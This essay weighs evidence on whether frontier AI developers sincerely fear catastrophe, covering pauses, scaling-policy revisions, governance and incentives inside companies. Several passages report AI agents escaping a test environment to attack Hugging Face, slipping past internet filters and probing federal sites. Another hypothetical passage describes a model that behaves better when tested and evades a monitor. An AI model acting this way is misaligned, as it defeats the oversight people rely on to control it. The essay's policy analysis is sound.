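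The restriction lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent most risky requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt more confident in those safeguards. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had urged Anthropic to do something similar in April, arguing that keeping powerful models for internal use is risky and that developers learn more about them from a general release.

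Since safety researchers disagreed about whether to restrict Mythos, a sincere developer could have decided either way. An insincere one also had reasons to restrict it, because if criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and furious governments. The episode is decent evidence that Anthropic takes cyberattacks seriously, but a company can do so without believing AI could kill everyone.

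Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a more permanent sacrifice. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

Moonshot lets people download its models and run them on their own computers, so it can't send risky requests to a weaker model as Anthropic does. Leaving the material out of training is one of the few precautions that still work once a model has been downloaded. Moonshot probably didn't lose many sales by doing so, because few legitimate customers choose a general-purpose model for its skill at breaking into computers.

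### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses were more closely related to the danger described in the extinction warnings, because they came after its agents had got out of control. The first pause came in July 2026, after agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

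OpenAI did not say what the cost was. For comparison, a developer whose research chips cost $10 billion a year would waste about $380 million by leaving them idle for two weeks. But OpenAI kept training and testing at a smaller scale, so many of its chips were presumably in use. It reportedly began training a stronger model on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

On 20 September an agent in another training run found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet, and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after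 disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of its safeguards, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped only one run at first, so the complete halt may have been shorter. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers ran as normal, so the pause did not directly reduce its revenue. It also says that OpenAI would abandon the affected run and start a new one, which could have cost more than the days of waiting.

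A company whose leaders did not fear human extinction might well have done the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and alarmed federal agencies, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Airlines ground planes after a crash for similar reasons.

One part of the slowdown OpenAI described in August is harder to explain this way. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold partly because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before going ahead. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had less reason to delay something that hadn't yet gone wrong. The US government wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop, either. Days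 after the second incident, President Trump said the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for Anthropic, its closest rival, to do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days before the August announcement that it didn't need to pause, because the safeguards described in its 186-page risk report were good enough. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first". OpenAI's pauses are therefore small examples of a developer pausing alone, but a developer can expect to catch up after a two-week pause, which it couldn't do if it stopped for good.

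Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. They can see when a company cancels a product launch, but they can't easily see whether a training run has stopped, or whether a postponed one would have been ready to start.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's most public refusal was over surveillance and weapons, and had little to do with extinction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that the company had already brought Claude into classified government systems, on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

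Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the designation put much more business at risk. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reported that several defence contractors had begun moving to other AI providers. It also noted that the laws behind the designation were meant for threats from foreign adversaries, and that one of them had been used publicly only once before, against a Swiss firm with Russian ties. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

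The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic had some selfish reasons to refuse. Many of its researchers joined because of its principles, and replacing any who quit in protest might have cost more than the contract was worth. Its leaders may also not have foreseen how severely the government would retaliate. Even so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been much easier, and the company kept fighting after the consequences became clear. This is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue, which counts against the view that everything they say is marketing.

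It is only indirect evidence of concern about extinction. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence can still object to machines choosing whom to kill. The two concerns are connected, because a rogue AI would be harder to stop if it could take over autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's two limits would make just as much sense if that could never happen.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic's stance on chip policy made some of its own suppliers "very angry", according to NDTV. The company has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, but it also benefits from them because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

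### Political money

Political donations show more about what people want from governments than open letters do, because donors have to spend money and pick a side. The largest early sums went to opponents of state AI safety laws. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national framework instead of separate state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

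Brockman's donation doesn't prove that he is unconcerned, because someone who feared AI could believe that 50 different state laws would slow careful developers without making anyone safer. But a person with that view should also want a strong national law and be able to say what it ought to contain. That explanation becomes less believable if the group he funds attacks candidates for supporting safety rules and never backs a serious alternative.

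Anthropic's donation was consistent with its warnings, and it risked annoying an administration the company was already in conflict with. But the sum was small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion three months later. The same share of a $1 million fortune would be about $21. Rules that Anthropic already follows would also burden its competitors more than they would burden Anthropic.

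### What the founders have promised

Anthropic's founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Forbes estimated Jack Clark's fortune at $21.3 billion in November 2026, so his share of the pledge would be about $17 billion. Anthropic was worth more than $1.5 trillion that month, so 5% of its stock would be worth more than $75 billion.

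Clark would still have more than $4 billion left, so the pledge wouldn't noticeably change how he lives. Founders who make such pledges mostly give up the influence that comes with a fortune, and they keep a good deal of that influence if they choose which causes receive the money.

A public pledge like this isn't normally binding. If the founders had moved their shares into a foundation, they couldn't take them back, and if they had signed a contract with a charity, a court might enforce it. Otherwise, a founder who changed their mind or kept delaying would face only criticism.

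A founder who believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe within a few years should want to give money away quickly. Founders usually can't sell shares for some months after a company goes public, so a lack of large gifts by December 2026 means little. If most of the money were still in Anthropic shares in 2029, it would be harder to believe that the founders expected a catastrophe soon.

The purpose of the giving matters too. Amodei wrote about the pledge in January 2026 while discussing how AI could concentrate wealth. Someone who worried about inequality but thought extinction impossible could make the same promise. Gifts to research on controlling superintelligence, or to groups working for a treaty, would be better evidence of sincere concern about catastrophic risk than gifts to hospitals.

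Anthropic's founders have also given up some control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, elects part of the board. Perrigo reported in 2024 that the trust could choose one of five directors and would be able to choose three by that November. Few founders let people with no financial stake choose a majority of the board.

The arrangement also benefits the founders by helping to protect them from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. ABC News notes that shareholders generally dislike this form because it gives the board more power at their expense. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

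### How much goes on safety

The share of its staff and computing power that a developer devotes to safety could be a better test than any single act, because the company has to keep paying for it after the publicity ends. No frontier developer seems to publish a figure that outsiders could compare with its rivals'.

The available figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing power it monitors. If monitored work used 30% of a company's chips, monitoring it would take another 6%. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, and paused non-essential training, after its models got out of test environments during the summer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so those engineers were just under 3% of its staff.

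It's also hard to decide what counts as safety spending. A monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files is a safety measure, but it's a selling point too, and any sensible company would build one. Spending on problems that no customer has yet, such as how to supervise a system far cleverer than its supervisors, would be a better test of sincerity. A company could publish that figure without telling competitors anything useful.

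### Closing the company

The most drastic proposal is for a frontier developer to shut itself down. It would announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that it doesn't want to be the company responsible. People worried about AI have discussed versions of this idea since at least 2025.

Supporters of a voluntary shutdown know that other developers could carry on. They hope that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed over AI risk, governments would take the danger seriously and other developers would start to believe that a coordinated stop is possible. They don't think this is likely to work, but they consider it more promising than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side.

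How likely it would have to be depends on what happens if it fails. In the earlier example of a careful newcomer, closing the company raised the overall risk of catastrophe from 21% to 26%. Suppose the shock might instead lead to a worldwide pause that cut the risk to 6%. If q is the chance of that happening, closing reduces the risk when

26 − 20q < 21,

so the pause needs a better than 25% chance. A founder who puts it at 5% could refuse to close the company and still be sincere.

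One objection is that a company that has closed can't do safety research. A company could instead stay open, stop building new models, and spend all its remaining money on safety work and on negotiating a slowdown. Supporters answer that much of the research can be done on existing models. Another objection is that investors might sue. Anthropic's directors have more legal room than most to put the public benefit first, but since November its investors have included members of the public, who recently bought shares at $83 and would lose money.

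The objection most relevant to sincerity is that outsiders would assume the company had closed because its business failed. AI companies have made enormous losses, and an executive who was running out of money would much rather claim to be protecting humanity than admit it. People who already thought AI was a bubble would take the closure as a sign that it was bursting. One critic of the proposal thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could hope to be believed, because a smaller developer would seem to be making an excuse for its losses.

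Closing a company would be a more convincing signal if the company were doing well at the time. If demand for its products were still strong and the closure cut the value of the founders' shares from billions of dollars to almost nothing, it would be hard to find a selfish explanation. Hardly anyone would believe the announcement if sales had been falling for a year, even if it were sincere.

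## Have promises of restraint held when they became expensive?

Instead of closing, a developer can promise to stop or slow down if its technology becomes too dangerous. While the danger is far off, the promise is easy to keep and even insincere companies will keep it, so a clean record proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones keep the promise once it becomes expensive. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is sincere would become 78% confident if it kept the promise and 27% confident if it broke it.

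In August 2026, US Senator Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their companies' safety promises and saying it was time to keep them (Sanders 2026). Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and it couldn't reduce the risk. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up, but it had withdrawn that promise six months before Sanders wrote.

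### What OpenAI promised

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI seems never to have invoked the clause, and it has hardly needed to explain why, because it decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close the rival is. The clause also doesn't apply while OpenAI believes it is level or ahead, and in September 2026 its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of human-level AI in their own products, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If someone could show that OpenAI had broken the promise, the company would face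 some embarrassment.

The second promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team, Superalignment. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". When both men left that month, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more widely into its research. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it met the pledge.

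This failure is harder to excuse because OpenAI had promised only a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", in July 2023. The pledge would have become easier to keep as the company's computing power grew. If that power grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would cover only 2% of the total by the end. The change since the pledge was probably that other teams wanted the chips more.

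OpenAI's record on its critical threshold is better. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts believed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, but in August it held back its largest training run partly because an unreleased model might have reached that level, which is roughly what the promise required. Since April 2025, however, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

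### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. No other developer had made such a definite promise to pause unilaterally.

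Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table, drawn from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists the changes that most affect how much the company would have to give up to keep its promise.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations due every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | No longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
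| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause alone removed |
| April 2026 | Threshold for AI-accelerated research clarified; an outside trust may request reviews |
| July 2026 | The same threshold narrowed; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the stricter standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level was many people misusing an unguarded one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only when the standard was about to apply.

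Still, Anthropic did apply the rest of the standard, although it wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough to need it. It built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and has since said it could do this at reasonable cost. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits several small lapses from the first year, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late. So until 2025 the company mostly kept its promise, and it could easily afford to.

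### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote on the same page that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its post announcing version 3.0. It said its test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a line, or to persuade governments or rivals to act. It also said that the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it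 could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their spirit. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", which makes the race justification part of the policy.

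Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old pledge when making important decisions. That seems to me the central complaint, but it has less force because a company can't be held to what its recruits believed. Anthropic had gained staff and goodwill from the pledge for more than two years, and it kept both when it withdrew the pledge.

Mowshowitz nevertheless credits Anthropic for admitting the change, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by someone who helped devise scaling policies in 2023, argues that such policies do more good as works in progress than as "sacred cows".

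The withdrawal is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. An executive who fears catastrophe but accepts the race justification would want to be free of a promise to stop alone, as would one who only wants to make money. But the race justification was just as available in 2023, when a pause would have cost a small start-up very little. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in almost $17 billion. Outsiders therefore have good reason to discount the next such promise, whatever they think of the people making it.

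### Crossing the line in November 2026

Anthropic's new policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of progress has doubled, or is expected to, and the doubling is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to even faster progress.

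Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold improvement, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement. The April and July revisions both clarified the definition in ways that made the threshold harder to reach. In April Anthropic specified that doubling researchers' productivity does not count on its own. In July it excluded the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other factors slow it down.

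In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. In the private version, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

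METR published its review on 5 November. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's work that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amendment to its S-1 that it had. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

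Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence before declaring the threshold met, so the declaration counts slightly in its favour. But it was about to sell shares, and buyers could have sued if it had reached this conclusion and hidden it. The news was also not necessarily bad for the sale, since on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan.

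The declaration also required little of Anthropic. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment systematically. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and omits important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

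An appendix does contain two promises to delay, but both depend on where competitors stand, which Anthropic judges for itself. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if its protections are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or secretive, the situation people at the company say they fear. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

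### How well companies keep easier promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tested a wider set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). From 2023 onwards, sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers scored each company against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, giving credit for what it had publicly disclosed.

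The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers could score only what was public, so a company that scored zero may have had good security and said nothing about it. The ranking also doesn't show which companies would keep a difficult promise. OpenAI ranked first, but the scoring didn't cover the 20% pledge it had made two years earlier. Most of the White House commitments were to do things that a large, careful company would do anyway, so the low average is mainly evidence that companies don't bother to prove they are keeping their word when nobody makes them.

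At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made a stricter promise. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself and can change.

### "We will if you will"

After giving up its promise to stop alone, Anthropic became, according to Axios, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It made the call on 4 June 2026 and disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

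Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale only days before the call, which critics saw as a way to look responsible while carrying on as usual. The timing fits that reading. The call cost Anthropic nothing if its leaders thought it would change nothing, but if they thought it made a global pause one percentage point more likely, and that a pause would halve the value of a $965 billion company, the expected cost was almost $5 billion. Anthropic was still working on proposals for limits in December, after it had sold the shares, which counts a little against the critics' view.

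The employees' statement, Pacing the Frontier, followed on 28 July. It warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They neither asked any company to slow down nor promised to do anything themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

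A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The number of signatories had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Signing carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied most of the names. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The 62 signatories at Meta probably risked more. Almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, so some people evidently saw a risk in signing, though signing anonymously also carried the least risk. Jacob Coxon signed under his own name, but his resignation six weeks later is much stronger evidence of his sincerity.

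In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of the plan's three steps, letting outside evaluators into the company, was a commitment. The other two were requests to everyone else, though Amodei's statement could be read as a promise about Anthropic. Anthropic repeated this position a month later in its S-1, which Mowshowitz reads as meaning that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down on its own. Anthropic was at least consistent, since it gave investors and the public the same condition.

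### Arguing over the speed limit

OpenAI's most specific proposal came on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better.

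Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said a limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

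Kaplan's objection is a good one, but a company that wanted to delay a limit indefinitely would also make it, because every measure has flaws. Anthropic can show that it isn't stalling by proposing a better measure and accepting a numerical limit. It took a small step in that direction by publishing its figures, which developers usually keep from their rivals.

| Commitment | What would trigger it | Who would check | Cost of breaking it |
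|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June call | A global pause mechanism | A body that doesn't exist yet | Embarrassment |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing, since it is a request | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's promises to delay | A clear lead, or proof that rivals are safe | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation, perhaps some staff |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Reaching an agreed level of ability | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

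A conditional commitment requires nothing of a company until somebody meets the condition, and as in the stag hunt, everyone can wait for everyone else. Until then, the best evidence of sincerity is whether a company helps to bring the condition about. Each of these schemes would need outsiders who can check what is happening inside a developer. But Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. If Bores is right, OpenAI has privately lobbied against the kind of outside oversight it publicly asks for, which would be stronger evidence about its intentions than anything in the November proposal.

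### Who can overrule the trust?

A company can make a promise more believable by giving someone else the power to enforce it. Anthropic has done this to a greater extent than its competitors, and its S-1 describes how.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The company's seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Founders and employees both own a lot of Anthropic stock, so the people who would lose the most money from a pause could together override the body meant to disregard it.

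Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that they can sue to enforce its terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. In a company worth more than $1.5 trillion, that stake would probably cost $100 billion or more.

The trust doesn't make the everyday decisions, either. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. They need approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. The board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but according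 to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it hadn't done so for the August one. Perhaps the trustees saw no need. There is no public example of them stopping something management wanted, so it's unclear what would happen if they tried.

Sharma suggests that boards check in advance whether a promise of restraint would hold by estimating how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customers and staff pay. A board that has set aside money for a delay is more likely to go through with one.

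Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little to force its directors to put humanity ahead of profit. According to experts cited by ABC News, the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit, and they seldom sue a company for favoring profit. By default, the board can also drop the status with a majority of shareholder votes. The founders have that majority, so the directors chosen by the trust would be the main obstacle to dropping it.

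### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators can't stop a release, but they can make a broken promise harder to hide. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require what it calls narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

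The arrangement has already produced findings that Anthropic might not have wanted. Weeks before the share sale, METR said publicly that the August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. A company that wanted only to appear scrutinized would have chosen a less critical evaluator.

The redactions were broader than they sound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the evaluators' findings depended on them, so readers at least know that some evidence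 is missing.

Anthropic has more control over some of METR's other work. For the summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR did that work unpaid, but it depends on Anthropic for access. Both developers give the evaluators access voluntarily. If either one withdrew it, the evaluators could do little except tell the public.

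## How do pay, hiring and competition shape what people say and believe?

An evaluator working inside a frontier developer could meet hundreds of frightened, well-meaning people and still see the company take a risk that most of them oppose. Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains how this could happen even if nobody there has bad intentions.

A company can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for its finances. In Kovarik's example, a developer must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company's value follows its market share, the first option costs it 10% of its value on average and the second costs 20%. A company that cared only about money would therefore accept any risk of extinction below 20% to avoid that loss. Its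 employees would die too, so one might expect them to stop the company from taking the risk.

### How a worried company releases a model

Imagine a developer that has finished a new model and must decide whether to delay it for three months of safety work. Releasing it now carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, and nobody at the company would knowingly accept more than 3%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

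Hiring influences the decision long before anyone makes it. Suppose that qualified engineers are honest but uncertain about the risk, and that their estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 7%, with a correct average of 4%. If only those who put the risk at 3% or less are willing to join, the staff's average estimate will be 2%, half the true risk, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Recruiters could have a similar effect without asking about catastrophe, by favoring candidates who seem keen to launch products.

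Pay gives the staff another reason to favour the launch. If a delay would cut the company's value by 10%, an engineer with $4 million in shares would lose $400,000. Owning the shares adds no matching reason to avoid extinction, because money would be useless then anyway. Economists who study corporate failures describe a similar problem at financial firms such as the insurer AIG, where short-term rewards encouraged managers to choose projects that looked safe but exposed the firm to a rare disaster.

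Meanwhile, one team has noticed that the model behaves better when it can tell it's being tested. Another has seen it get around a monitor, and a third knows that the replacement won't be ready for months. Each problem looks manageable alone. Anyone who knew about all three would put the risk well above 2%, but the teams report to different managers and rarely talk.

One engineer does work out the overall risk and refuses to approve the release. A manager spends a week moving the engineer to another project and finding a colleague who will approve the release. If 30 engineers had refused together, the company would have had to wait, but none of them knows who else would refuse. The engineer leaves a few months later and is replaced by someone who took the job because they thought the risk was low.

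The executives hear no serious objection from the staff and release the model on time. They may also mention their duty to shareholders, though Kovarik isn't sure how much that duty drives such decisions and how much it's an excuse for not causing trouble.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that launch quickly tend to outgrow their rivals, and the habits that speed up launches spread as a result. Kovarik presents the mechanisms to show that this could happen, not to describe a real developer, and allows that the overall effect inside real companies might even favour responsible behaviour. But if the argument is right, there is little reason to trust Anthropic because someone like Evan Hubinger is sincere, or to doubt a company's engineers because it launched something recklessly.

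### What an insider thought of the argument

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied that selective hiring is "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. But leogao doubted two of the other steps. Keeping information within separate teams probably isn't a big part of the explanation, at least so far, because OpenAI hasn't often done it, and leogao doesn't think it determines whether many people worry about extinction. Leogao also said that people don't really get fired for caring about extinction. The one arguable case was Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the circumstances were complicated. According to leogao, most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

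A bigger problem for the argument is leogao's guess that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't consider extinction a serious possibility. If so, the company has few fears to overcome. Another commenter wasn't surprised, but called it "insane" that company heads keep warning of extinction while most of their staff don't take them seriously, and asked whether discussing the disagreement was taboo. leogao thought the silence didn't need a taboo to explain it, since most people treat their job as just a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinions about delivery drones. A third person objected that OpenAI hadn't started out like that. If worried people leave and others like them don't apply, the indifference of those who remain is a result of selection.

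On the day Pacing the Frontier came out, about 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed it, compared with about 10% of Anthropic's. The difference suggests that worried people have gathered at Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon also reported, although an employee can be worried without signing a statement.

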